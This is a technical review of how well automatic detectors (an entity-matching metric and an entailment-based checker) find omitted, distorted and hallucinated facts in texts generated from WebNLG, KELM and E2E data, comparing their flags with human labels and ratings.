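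To find out how many of the flags were right, Faille and colleagues checked output from five of the 2020 systems by hand, about 500 texts according to the thesis. They report what they call the rate of false positives, meaning the share of flagged entities that were in fact present in the text. This is 1 minus precision. (The same term often refers to the share of all present entities that a detector wrongly flags, which is 1 minus specificity and would be a far smaller number here.)

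| System | Texts with a flagged entity, of 1,779 | Flagged entities that were present |
|---|---|---|
| RALI | 51 (3%) | 100% |
| Huawei | 66 (4%) | 81% |
| FBConvAI | 158 (9%) | 52% |
| bt5 | 354 (20%) | 49% |
| ORANGE | 846 (48%) | 13% |

The flags are less reliable for a system that seems to omit fewer entities, again because of the base rate. A better system omits fewer entities, but its text contains about as many mentions that the matcher can overlook, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags.

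The published counts roughly fit this account. If the checked flags were typical, the matcher raised between about 50 and 200 false alarms per system. The number of entities that were actually missing varied far more, from none for RALI to about 1,000 for ORANGE. For a good system, false alarms can make up most or all of the reported error rate, so a user would have to correct for them to get an accurate rate.

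Faille and colleagues' choice of texts may exaggerate the contrast. For the three systems with the fewest flags, they checked texts with one or two undetected entities, but for bt5 and ORANGE they checked texts with one, three or five. A text in which the matcher cannot find three or five entities is probably very short or garbled, so its flags are more likely to be right. Of ORANGE's 846 flagged texts, 600 had only one undetected entity, and the share of false alarms among these may well be higher than 13%.

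Repeated entities also help explain RALI's figure of 100%. Its 51 flagged texts involve only nine distinct entities, because the same entities occur in many WebNLG graphs. RALI is rule-based, so it presumably words an entity in much the same way each time, and if the matcher cannot recognise that wording, it fails on every text that contains it. The 51 texts are therefore closer to nine independent mistakes than to 51. Nine more entries in the synonym dictionary might have reduced RALI's rate from 3% to zero. With a different selection of graphs, the nine entities might have come up much more or much less often.

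Faille and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is best at detecting systems with low adequacy, and the check supports this. The difference between 3% for RALI and 48% for ORANGE is too large for false alarms to explain. But the matcher cannot rank the best systems against each other. Huawei had 15 more flagged texts than RALI, and the check suggests that most flags for both systems were wrong. The check also does not prove that RALI omitted nothing, since Faille and colleagues do not report checking the texts without flags.

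### Agreement with human ratings

Faille and colleagues compared ESA with human ratings collected by the organisers of both competitions. In 2017, raters scored each text's faithfulness to its data from 1 to 3. For 2020, the comparison uses the slider scores for data coverage, relevance and correctness. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The middle row is from the main paper, and the other rows are from the thesis.

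| Texts compared | 2017, faithfulness | 2020, data coverage | 2020, correctness | 2020, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| At least one undetected entity | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| At least two undetected entities | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Faille and colleagues suggest that the 2020 ratings agree less well with ESA because the criteria had changed and the raters were subjective. None of the criteria was specifically about entities. Data coverage, for instance, was about whether the text included all the properties. The matcher's false alarms probably contributed too. By 2020 most texts had a perfect ESA, and many of the lower scores among the better systems were matcher errors. The 2020 correlations rise when texts with perfect scores are left out, which fits this explanation. The 2017 texts had many more real omissions, and the correlation for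 that year is highest when all texts are included.

ESA was not clearly better than existing metrics at predicting the ratings. One of these, METEOR, compares a text's words with those in human-written reference texts, allowing for synonyms. On the 2017 texts with at least one undetected entity, METEOR had a correlation of 0.72 with faithfulness, against 0.66 for ESA. On the corresponding 2020 texts, ESA did better on data coverage, with 0.57 against 0.49. ESA also has the practical advantage of needing only the input graph, not reference texts.

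Faille and colleagues argue that some of the human ratings were wrong, so a low correlation with them does not always mean the metric is flawed. They read the texts on which the human rating and the ESA score disagreed most, counting an ESA below 0.4 as low and one above 0.9 as high.

| Disagreement | Texts | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, low ESA, 2017 | 7 | 6 lacked entities, 1 was garbled |
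| High rating, low ESA, 2020 | 4 | All lacked entities |
| Low rating, high ESA, 2017 | 41 | 25 had other errors of meaning, 9 had added entities, 3 lacked entities, 4 were correct |
| Low rating, high ESA, 2020 | 20 | 15 had wrong or invented properties, 2 had spelling or repetition problems, 3 were correct |

Some of the ratings are hard to defend. One graph lists the two genres, writer, running time, release date and preceding song of "Mermaid" by the band Train. The text omits the genres, writer and running time, and garbles the title of the preceding song. Its ESA is 0.29, yet the raters gave it 99.3 out of 100 for data coverage. Seven correct texts also received low ratings. In the thesis, Faille suggests that people may overlook a correct meaning if the text is clumsy and difficult to read.

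However, the raters were right more often than the matcher. Of the 72 texts, 54 had a real problem and a low rating from the raters, but the matcher had found nothing wrong with them. One such text describes the film English Without Tears, "whose draft team is Nicholas Brodszky", and calls the running time a draft pick. Brodszky composed the film's music. All the entities are present, so the text has an ESA of 1, but the raters gave it 23.5 for correctness.

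The disputed cases therefore only partly support Faille and colleagues' claim that an automatic metric may be more reliable than human ratings. In the 11 texts with high ratings and low scores, the matcher was better than the raters at judging whether a text mentions its entities. But the raters had a broader task, on which the matcher missed most of the errors. The disputed cases were also the most extreme disagreements, so we cannot infer from them how often the matcher or the raters are wrong on ordinary texts.

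### Searching for added entities

Reversing the search lets the same tools look for additions. Faille and colleagues took all the entities that the linker recognised in a text and kept those that were not in the graph. In the text about Blaha, this could catch NASA. In a real example, a text about the cartoon character Bananaman correctly places the BBC's Broadcasting House in London, although the graph does not mention London.

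The search flagged 586 texts across the 16 systems of 2020. They checked these by hand too and confirmed 536 of them, or 91%. Almost half of the flagged texts came from ORANGE, and all 288 of its flags were correct. Without ORANGE, 83% of the flags were still correct, although for bt5 only 17 of 36 were.

The reverse search is probably more reliable because the linker has to recognise a name in the text before it can flag an addition. It flags an omission whenever it fails to find a name, which can happen because of an unusual spelling, a missing synonym or an overlap with another name.

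A recognised name that is absent from the graph can be a distortion rather than an addition. One text, for example, has "Aaron Turner" instead of Andrew Rayel, a different musician. The reverse search reports Turner as added, and the ordinary search should report Rayel as missing because the two names have little spelling in common. A human annotator would mark a single distortion. Faille and colleagues also found names so garbled that the linker could not connect them to the right entity, such as "Mr. millis" for John Mills.

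Nobody measured the recall of the reverse search, and it is likely to be low. The linker can recognise only entities in its knowledge base, so it would miss an invented person with an unfamiliar name, a wrong date or a false claim about entities that belong in the text. The figures are more useful for comparing systems. UPC-POE had the most texts with undetected entities in 2020, at 51%, but the search found added entities in only four of its 1,779 texts. ORANGE had almost as many texts with undetected entities, at 48%, and the search found added entities in 16% of its texts.

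## Automatic and manual labels compared on the same texts

The 2021 hand checks of the matcher covered about 500 texts from five systems. In 2024, Faille and colleagues compared the matcher with human annotators on 12,886 texts, all from a single system. They mainly wanted to find out where in a neural network omissions and distortions arise. They ran most of their analyses twice, once with the matcher's labels and once with the annotators', so readers can see which results depend on whose labels are used.

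### The texts and their labels

The system was BART, in which an encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder uses them to write the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Faille and colleagues fine-tuned the large version, with 400 million parameters, on the WebNLG training set. They then used it to describe all 16,657 WebNLG graphs and 6,000 graphs from KELM, whose graphs come from the knowledge base Wikidata. The KELM sample had 1,000 graphs of each size from one to six triples.

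BART reads a graph as a string, and a different order of the triples can lead to a different text. Faille and colleagues therefore entered the larger graphs in several orders, which gave 93,488 inputs, and kept the 71,644 distinct texts that resulted. (Texts about the same graph are likely to share errors, so they are not independent observations.)

This BART was fairly weak, with a BLEU score of 0.31, below the BART systems in the 2020 competition that had extra pretraining. Faille and colleagues joined the parts of each triple without separators, so the graph about Nurhan Atasoy starts with "Nurhan_AtasoyawardState_Award". This may have made names harder to copy. The matcher flagged 54% of its texts for WebNLG test graphs, compared with 9% for FBConvAI, a BART system from the competition. The high error rate was useful for a study that needed many errors, but it is not typical of BART systems.

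The matcher labelled all 71,644 texts. Three master's students then labelled 12,886 of the texts it had flagged, marking every input entity as mentioned, not mentioned or distorted. They covered all the flagged WebNLG texts and 3,259 of the 23,533 flagged KELM texts. The instructions describe only a text and a list of entities, so the students probably could not see which entities the matcher had flagged. They spent 587 hours, or about 2.7 minutes per text. At that speed, labelling the rest of the 71,644 texts would have taken another 2,700 hours.

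### Why precision fell from 0.75 to 0.52

Faille and colleagues compared the matcher's flags with the omissions the students had marked. Precision was 0.52, recall 0.66 and the F-measure 0.58. They concluded that the automatic labels were not completely reliable and based their main experiments on the manual ones.

The same paper introduces the matcher with a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.75. Those figures come from the 2021 evaluation, in which Faille and colleagues scored how well it found mentions, not missing entities, so they don't show that the matcher has become much worse.

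The texts also differed. Crowdworkers wrote the 2021 texts and seldom misspelt a name beyond recognition, but BART often did. In the 2024 figures, a flag on such a name counts as a false alarm because the students labelled these names as distorted and the flags were compared only with omissions. The synonym dictionary was built for WebNLG and probably does not cover many of the entities in the KELM graphs.

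In the published counts, the result depends on the kind of graph. BART's fine-tuning data lacked some of the entities and whole categories in the WebNLG test set, and it included none of the KELM graphs.

| | WebNLG training | WebNLG development | WebNLG test | KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 35,373 | 4,534 | 6,367 | 25,370 |
| Texts flagged by the matcher | 5,526 (16%) | 661 (15%) | 3,440 (54%) | 23,533 (93%) |
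| Flagged texts checked by hand | 5,526 | 661 | 3,440 | 3,259 |
| Checked texts with an omission | 23% | 26% | 62% | 81% |
| Checked texts with an omission or distortion | 34% | 39% | 93% | 97% |
| Entities flagged in all flagged texts | 10,006 | 1,110 | 5,691 | 57,655 |
| Omissions found in checked texts | 1,374 | 176 | 3,087 | 4,459 |
| Distortions found in checked texts | 734 | 104 | 4,746 | 3,450 |

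On the training graphs, the matcher flagged 10,006 entities as missing, while the students found 1,374 missing entities in the same texts. Even if the matcher had caught all 1,374, only 14% of its flags would be correct. Counting flagged distortions as correct too would raise this maximum to 21%. Two-thirds of the flagged training texts had no omitted or distorted entities.

Most of the difference between the training and test graphs seems to come from the base rate. Suppose that the texts without flags were all correct. Then the matcher wrongly flagged 11% of the correct training texts, 9% of the correct development texts and 8% of the correct test texts. These shares are much alike. But the students confirmed an error in only 5% of all training texts, compared with 50% of all test texts. With so few errors to find, a false alarm on one correct text in nine is enough to make most flags wrong.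 (A similar estimate for KELM gives 27%, but it relies on a sample of the flagged texts and on the assumption that the few unflagged ones were correct.)

The wrong flags also have different causes in the training and test texts. Of the flagged test texts without an omission, 81% contained a distortion, so the matcher had usually flagged a text that did have an error, though of a different type. Only 14% of the corresponding training texts contained a distortion. In the rest, the matcher had failed to recognise a correct mention. A better synonym dictionary could help with the training texts but would do little for the test texts, where the matcher would need a way to recognise distortions.

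The counts don't fit a precision of 0.52 over all the checked texts. With a recall of 0.66, the matcher would have found about 6,000 of the 9,096 omissions. It flagged at least 20,066 entities in those texts, so its precision would be 30% at most. Faille and colleagues don't explain the calculation, but they may have scored only the 6,249 texts in which the students had found an omission. A precision of 0.52 would then require about 1.8 flags per text, close to the average for flagged WebNLG texts. If so, the figure leaves out the texts in which the students found no omission, where every flag was wrong, and someone using the matcher on a new collection should expect lower precision.

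In the KELM counts, 3,167 texts have a distortion, and the same number have an omission or a distortion. Both counts can be right only if every text with an omission also had a distortion. This was true of 70% of the texts with an omission in the WebNLG test set and 7% in the training set. One of the two KELM counts may be a copying error, which makes it less certain that more KELM texts had distortions than omissions. Such an error wouldn't affect the counts per entity.

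### Errors in the texts that nobody checked

The students labelled every entity in each text they read, so they could find omissions the matcher had overlooked. This is why the measured recall is below 100%. But they didn't read the 38,484 texts without a flag. If one of those texts lacks an entity, the omission is missing from the reference labels and doesn't lower the matcher's recall. Faille and colleagues mention this possible bias in a footnote. They chose the design to avoid spending the students' time on correct texts.

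Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to receive the definitive examination than those who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unexamined patients makes sensitivity, the medical term for recall, look too high and specificity too low. The bias does not affect precision because precision is calculated from the positive results alone.

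The effect can be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. If the people with biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result, the scan detected about 67 cancers in the full group and missed about 50, a sensitivity of 57%.

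This correction is possible because some people with normal scans had a biopsy. It depends heavily on the five cancers found among them, and simulations in the same study indicated that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. No such correction is possible for the BART texts, because nobody checked any unflagged texts for this comparison.

A rough calculation shows how much omissions in the unflagged texts could lower the matcher's recall. WebNLG accounts for 36,647 of the unflagged texts, and the students found 4,637 omissions in the flagged ones. Assuming the matcher's recall of 0.66 applies to these omissions, its true recall would be 0.61 if 1% of the unflagged texts had one omission each, and 0.47 if 5% did. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged texts would have shown which rate is more realistic.

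Faille and colleagues may have had the data to measure the matcher's recall. For a separate experiment, they annotated 2,000 texts for 500 test graphs, apparently whether or not the matcher had flagged them. They used these labels only to compare ways of generating text and did not report recall.

This selection is more likely to miss distortions than omissions, because the matcher accepts mildly misspelt names. If "Donosan Bears" for Doosan Bears is the only error in a text, the matcher probably won't flag the text and no student will read it. The distortions in the manual data come from texts that the matcher flagged because of a badly garbled name or for another reason. So the nearly equal totals, 9,096 omissions and 9,034 distortions, don't mean that BART makes the two errors equally often.

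The matcher missed many distortions even in the texts that the students read. The students found 7,833 omitted or distorted entities in the flagged test texts, but the matcher had flagged only 5,691. It must have counted at least 2,142 of the faulty entities as correctly mentioned.

### Why no threshold isolates distortions

The matcher labels each entity as found or not found, while the students had three labels to choose from. The matcher's label for a distorted entity depends mainly on whether the entity's spelling distance from the correct name is above or below 0.4.

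The text about Nurhan Atasoy has one distortion of each kind: her garbled name, at a distance of 0.54, and the misworded award, at 0.36. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would get both labelled as mentions and lowering it to 0.3 would get both labelled as omissions, but no threshold would get either labelled as a distortion.

Adding a second threshold to detect distortions would fail on examples that Faille and colleagues give in the paper and in Faille's thesis. The matcher would treat very small distances as mentions, very large ones as omissions and those in between as distortions. The table lists some of the examples with their edit distance, divided by the length of the longer string.

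| Entity in the graph | Closest words in the text | Distance | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crémazie station | "Cremazie station" | 0.06 | Mentioned |
| Doosan Bears | "Donosan Bears" | 0.08 | Distorted |
| Lee Jae-hak | "Lee Lee-hak" | 0.18 | Distorted |
| 1997 | "1996" | 0.25 | Distorted |
| Daegu High School | "High School" | 0.35 | Not mentioned |
| State Award for Superior Achievement | "State Award for Superior Excellence" | 0.36 | Distorted |
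| Lionsgate | "Lionsburg" | 0.44 | Distorted |
| 125800 mm | "125 m" | 0.44 | Mentioned |
| Nurhan Atasoy | "Guran Ataturk" | 0.54 | Distorted |

"Lionsburg" and "125 m" are the same distance from their entities, four edits over nine characters, but only the first is an error. The missing high school has a smaller distance than the distorted award. The labels overlap because spelling distance counts the characters that differ, while the label depends on how the difference affects the meaning. One wrong digit gives a different year, but several missing characters may only reflect a change from millimetres to metres. A matcher could treat numbers and units separately, and this one has rules for some quantities. Such rules would still not identify "Vietnamese High School" as a different school rather than a misspelling of Daegu High School.

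Three of these examples come from one sample text that the students received with their instructions. It places a pitcher called "Lee Lee-hak" in both the "Donosan Bears" and the "Vietnamese High School", and describes him as a US citizen. According to the model answer, the text mentions one of the graph's five entities (pitcher), distorts two (the player and the team) and omits two (the high school and "Human"). On spelling alone, the matcher would accept all of them except "Human", so it would miss both distortions and the omission of the high school. Hardly any writer would include the word "Human" in a sentence about a baseball player.

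"Human" is in the graph because Wikidata records what kind of thing each item is. Leaving it out of the text counts as an omission, but a reader would probably not miss it. If many KELM graphs contain such entities, they may explain part of KELM's high omission rate. Another sample text calls the astronaut Buzz Aldrin "Edwin E. Aldrin, Jr." The graph lists both names as separate entities, and the model answer marks "Buzz_Aldrin" as not mentioned. The text leaves out his nickname, but it clearly mentions the man. So some of the manually labelled omissions are less serious than the word "omission" suggests, even where the students followed their instructions correctly.

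### Overlap between decoding strategies

To find the source of the errors, Faille and colleagues first examined decoding, which chooses each token from the probabilities that BART calculates. They generated texts for the 1,779 WebNLG test graphs with four decoding strategies. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and continues the best ones. Top-k and top-p sampling choose at random among the more probable tokens. If omissions were mainly due to decoding, each strategy should omit different entities.

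The overlap is the number of entities that both strategies omitted divided by the number that at least one omitted, so it is 1 when the two strategies omitted exactly the same entities. It was calculated with the matcher's labels on all the texts and with manual labels on the texts for 500 graphs.

| Strategies compared | Matcher's flags | Manual omissions | Manual distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
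| Greedy and beam search | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Greedy and top-k | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Greedy and top-p | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Beam search and top-k | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Beam search and top-p | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Top-k and top-p | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Faille and colleagues found the automatic and manual results similar and concluded that the decoding strategy has a limited effect on omissions and even less on distortions. The manual labels support the conclusion about distortions. For omissions, the overlap is only moderate, at 0.53 to 0.63, so the strategy seems to make some difference. The matcher also flagged 47% of the texts from greedy decoding and about 55% of those from each of the other strategies.

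For the three pairs without greedy decoding, the matcher's labels overlap clearly more than the manual omissions do. The matcher's errors could explain this. If it doesn't recognise a correct wording of an entity, it will wrongly flag an omission for every strategy that uses that wording, and the repeated error will look like a consistent omission. The matcher also flags severe distortions, which overlap more than omissions do. But the two sets of labels cover different numbers of texts, and the pairs with greedy decoding don't show the same gap, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

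The averages may also be too high if Faille and colleagues counted texts without any omission as perfect overlap. They don't say how they treated such texts, but counting them this way would explain why the median overlap is 1 for nearly all pairs.

### Comparing vectors with and without an entity

They next examined the encoder with probes, which test whether a property can be read from a network's internal vectors. If a probe can identify from a graph's vectors which entity BART will omit, then some information about the error is present before the decoder starts generating text.

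Their first probe involves no training. It starts from the assumption that an omitted entity has left only a weak trace in the encoder's output. If so, removing that entity from the graph should change the output less than removing an entity that BART goes on to mention. The probe works as follows:

1. Encode the graph and average the resulting vectors into a single vector, g.
2. Replace one omitted entity with a placeholder for an unknown word, encode the graph again and average as before. Call the result g∖o.
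3. Do the same for each mentioned entity m in turn, which gives a vector g∖m for each.
4. Compare g with each new vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction.
5. Count the case as a success if g is more similar to g∖o than it is, on average, to the vectors g∖m.

If omitted and mentioned entities left equally strong traces, about half of the cases would be successes. The table shows the actual share of successes for each source of labels. "Seen" test graphs resemble those used in fine-tuning, and "unseen" ones contain new entities and categories.

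| Labels | All | Training | Development | Test, seen | Test, unseen | KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual omissions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Matcher's flags | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Manual distortions | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Faille and colleagues compare the averages of 0.68 and 0.66 and conclude that the matcher is accurate enough for this kind of experiment. But the averages agree partly by coincidence. The matcher's labels give a much higher result on the training graphs (0.83 against 0.64) and a lower one on KELM (0.65 against 0.77), and these differences largely cancel out.

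The two averages also combine the groups in different proportions. KELM supplies 71% of the texts that the matcher flagged but only 42% of those in which the students found an omission. If the manual results had the same mix as the automatic ones, their average would be about 0.73 instead of 0.68, and the gap would grow from 0.02 to about 0.07.

The result for the training graphs is the most worrying, because at least 86% of the matcher's flags there were not omissions. The figure of 0.83 must mainly describe entities that BART mentioned but the matcher failed to recognise. These entities may share a feature, such as an unusual format, that also makes the encoder's output less sensitive to their removal. Whatever the cause, the probe gives a stronger result for the matcher's mistakes than for real omissions, so a high score with automatic labels is weak evidence about omissions.

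The manual labels still support the main idea, with 0.68 overall and results above one half in every group, although 0.52 on unseen test graphs is practically chance. They also show a difference between the two errors that the matcher's labels cannot. The average for distortions is 0.44, slightly below chance, which suggests that a distorted entity usually leaves at least as strong a trace as a correct one. The training and development graphs are exceptions, at 0.70 and 0.68, so the difference doesn't hold everywhere.

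### Training a classifier to predict the errors

The second probe is a small neural network that takes the vectors for a graph and an entity and predicts whether BART will express the entity correctly. Faille and colleagues trained separate versions on different labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors and the share of correct mentions that the probe identifies, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the larger, two-layer network. The last column covers only entities that are omitted in some texts and mentioned in others.

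| Labels for training and testing | F-measure | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, entities with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual omissions | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Manual omissions and distortions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Matcher's flags | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Each probe was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the higher F-measure of the probe trained on the matcher's flags (0.79) doesn't show that it detects omissions better than the probe trained on manual labels. That probe is good at predicting the matcher's flags, including the false alarms. False alarms may be easier to predict than real omissions because the matcher tends to fail on the same entities each time, as it did with the nine entities behind all of RALI's flags.

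The last column supports this explanation. For entities with both outcomes, the probe can't get the answer from the entity's identity alone and has to use something about the particular graph. The probe trained on manual omissions drops only from 0.77 to 0.74, while the one trained on the matcher's flags drops from 0.83 to 0.63. Faille and colleagues describe the results on automatic labels as slightly lower, which seems too mild, since that probe loses more than half of its advantage over guessing.

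They also ran two control experiments to rule out other explanations for the manual results. When they shuffled the labels in the training data, balanced accuracy fell to 0.50. When they replaced the encoder's weights with random numbers, it fell to 0.49, even though the probe could still have recognised individual words. So the probe depends on what BART has learned and isn't just memorising its training examples.

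The controls don't rule out that the probe relies on simple properties of the graph. Faille and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on 12 such properties, including the number of triples, the position of the entity and how often it occurs. For omissions and distortions together, it reached an F-measure of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for their one-layer probe and 0.82 for the two-layer one. For omissions alone, it reached only 0.37, while the two-layer probe reached 0.69. The comparison is rough because the test sets were different, but the evidence that the probe uses information specific to the encoder is clearly stronger for omissions alone than for the two errors combined.

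To see whether automatic labels could replace manual ones, Faille and colleagues correlated the predictions of probes trained on each. The predictions of the probe trained on the matcher's flags had a correlation of 0.70 with those of the probe trained on manual omissions, and 0.07 with those of the probe trained on manual distortions. Because these correlations are between the predictions of two probes, 0.70 does not measure agreement between the matcher and the students, but it suggests that a probe trained on automatic labels would identify many of the same omissions as one trained on manual labels.

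The figure of 0.07 means that the matcher's labels are useless for studying distortions with this method. Faille and colleagues attribute this to the approximate string matching, which counts a mildly distorted name as a correct mention. A probe trained on the automatic data therefore learns to treat such names as correct, while one trained on manually labelled distortions learns to treat them as errors. The severe distortions that the matcher does flag are too few, or too mixed up with other flags, to make up for this.

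A further test was possible only with manual labels. The probe trained on omissions had a balanced accuracy of 0.48 on distortions, and the one trained on distortions had 0.51 on omissions, both at chance level. The information in the encoder's vectors that predicts an omission therefore seems to be of no use for predicting a distortion. This is the best evidence in the study that the two errors arise differently inside BART. However, the probes show only a correlation. Faille and colleagues point out that to establish that the encoder causes the errors, one would have to alter the vectors and observe the effect on the text.

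### A second model with automatic labels only

Faille and colleagues repeated the experiments with T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, to see whether their results applied beyond BART. They had no manual labels for its texts, so they used only automatic ones. The probe without training succeeded in 89% of cases, compared with 66% for BART with automatic labels, and the two-layer classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. They conclude that both probes can be used to analyse omissions in another encoder.

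The BART results cast doubt on this conclusion. On BART's training graphs, the matcher's labels raised the first probe's result from 0.64 to 0.83 and made the classifier look more accurate than it was on manually labelled omissions. The same could have happened with T5, where the matcher flagged 19% of the texts for training graphs. If T5 described these graphs about as well as BART did, most of those flags are false alarms. The probes may well work on T5, but the published results are not enough to tell its omissions from the matcher's mistakes.

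A simple comparison of error rates is safer. On the WebNLG test graphs, the matcher flagged 37% of T5's texts and 54% of BART's. It wrongly flagged only about 8% of BART's correct test texts, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 17-percentage-point difference, unless the matcher handles T5's wording much better than BART's. T5 therefore probably omits or badly distorts entities in fewer of these texts. On the training graphs, the matcher flagged more of T5's texts (19%) than BART's (16%), but this small difference is weak evidence because two-thirds of BART's flagged texts had no error in their entities.

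## Checking texts with entailment models

A detector that compares spellings can find names but cannot check properties, because a text can express the same property in many different words. Dušek and Kasner's 2020 detector compares meanings instead, using an entailment model. The model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and calculates the probabilities of three cases: the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral case). They used a version of RoBERTa, a neural language model, that had already been trained for this task on a large collection of English sentence pairs, and did not train it further on graphs or generated texts.

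### The two-way check

The detector works in three steps:

1. Turn each triple into a sentence with a template. For restaurant data, Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates by hand, such as "[subject] is located in the [object]". For WebNLG, they took human-written texts about single triples and replaced the names with blanks. A property without a template gets a universal one, "The [property] of [subject] is [object]".
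2. To find omissions, use the generated text as the premise and test each of these sentences as a hypothesis. A fact counts as omitted unless entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes.
3. To find hallucinations, join all the sentences into one premise and test the generated text as the hypothesis. Again, anything other than entailment is a failure.

The two facts in their example are that a place called Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

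| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | "Blue Spice is a pub." | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

The text therefore gets the label "omission + hallucination". Its confidence score is 0.04, the lowest of the three entailment probabilities. This score is a rough measure of how likely the text is to be correct.

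The second step identifies the missing fact, but the third cannot show that the words about kids are the unsupported part. Testing the text against one fact at a time would not help, because a text that combines two facts does not follow from either alone.

Distortions usually fail both checks. Using the contradiction probability to recognise them is risky, as the example shows. Blue Spice could be a pub according to the text, since many pubs admit children, yet the model puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.87. Perhaps pubs and children seldom appeared together in its training data. The detector's label is still right, because it depends only on whether entailment is the most probable class.

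### Slot error scripts

The restaurant data come from E2E, a dataset that was also used in a competition. Each input has at most eight attributes, or slots, such as the type of food, the price range and the area. With so few slots and values, a script can search a text for every expected wording. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, describe such a script, which they tuned on 500 texts. From its output they calculate the slot error rate:

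SER = (added slots + missing slots + slots with a wrong value) / (slots in the input)

One input describes a coffee shop called Cotto with seven slots, including a price of less than £20 and a riverside location. A crowdworker's text for it leaves out the price and puts Cotto in the city centre. With one slot missing and one wrong, the slot error rate is 2/7, or 29%. The script can recognise the wrong location as a distortion because it has patterns for the other possible locations, whereas the two-way check uses only the input. But the script can miss a value that is worded unexpectedly. When another text gave Cotto "a price range of £20", the script recorded the price as missing. Writing patterns by hand is also practical only for a narrow subject like this one.

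### Accuracy on easy and difficult texts

Dušek and Kasner tested their detector on 2,230 WebNLG texts that crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 3, counting a text as correct if its average rating was 2.5 or more. The detector agreed with these labels on 77.5% of the texts, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.77. For 13,230 restaurant texts from the E2E competition, they used a slot error script as the reference, so those results measure agreement between two detectors. Accuracy was 0.91 on four labels (correct, omission, hallucination, or both errors) and 0.93 on whether the text had any error.

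The templates mattered more for the restaurant data than for WebNLG. With only the universal template, four-label accuracy on the restaurant data fell from 0.91 to 0.85, while two-label accuracy on WebNLG fell only from 0.775 to 0.768. Dušek and Kasner conclude that the templates they had extracted from WebNLG were poor.

They also had expert labels for two smaller sets of restaurant texts: 400 generated by the neural system TGen and 200 written by crowdworkers. The table gives the accuracy on four labels. The first row follows from the published precision and recall, which imply 38 faulty texts among the system outputs and 80 among the crowdworkers' texts.

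| Detector | TGen outputs | Human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "correct" | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Entailment, handwritten templates | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Entailment, universal template | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Slot error script | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| Slug2Slug, a keyword matcher | 0.995 | 0.69 |

With four labels, the entailment detector did no better on the human-written texts than a script that approves everything. Part of the drop comes from the higher base rate, but the detector also did worse. It caught 36 of the 38 faulty system outputs but only 50 of the 80 faulty human texts, and it wrongly flagged 2% of the correct system outputs and 25% of the correct human texts. With two labels, Cohen's kappa fell from 0.88 on the system outputs to 0.38 on the human texts.

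Dušek and Kasner attribute the gap to the greater variety of human writing. TGen mostly repeats common phrases from its training data, so almost any detector that can handle those phrases will do well on its outputs. Slug2Slug found every faulty system output but missed 45% of the faulty human texts. The slot error script erred on 2 of the 400 system outputs and 39 of the 200 human texts.

The system outputs were also easy because their only slot errors were omissions. Dušek and colleagues read them and found 46 missing slots but no added or wrong ones. The accuracy of 0.98 therefore reflects how well the detector found omissions and how rarely it raised false alarms. It doesn't measure how many hallucinations or distortions the detector would catch.

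The human-written texts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the disputed cases are about whether a text has to call a restaurant a restaurant. Excluding that value raises recall to 0.976 and accuracy to 0.765, so nearly all the remaining mistakes must be false alarms. Still, the human-written texts are probably the better guide for a modern system that varies its wording.

A test set can be easy for one detector and hard for another. Faille and colleagues' matcher was first tested on human texts, in which names are seldom garbled. The test would have been more informative if those texts had contained the same kinds of wording and error as the texts the matcher was meant to check.

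### The check of 100 disagreements

Dušek and Kasner manually checked 100 random disagreements per dataset between the detector and the reference to see which was correct.

| Verdict | WebNLG, against crowd ratings | Restaurants, against the script |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 51 | 34 |
| Detector right | 42 | 45 |
| Neither, or undecided | 7 | 18 |

*Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022) explains that the restaurant column adds up to 97 because three judgements are missing. Both samples are too small to show reliably whether the detector or the reference is right more often. The judges were the detector's own developers and worked without written instructions. When they and other annotators repeated the check, some verdicts changed.

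The causes are more informative than the totals. A disagreement could have several causes or none of those listed.

| Dataset | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
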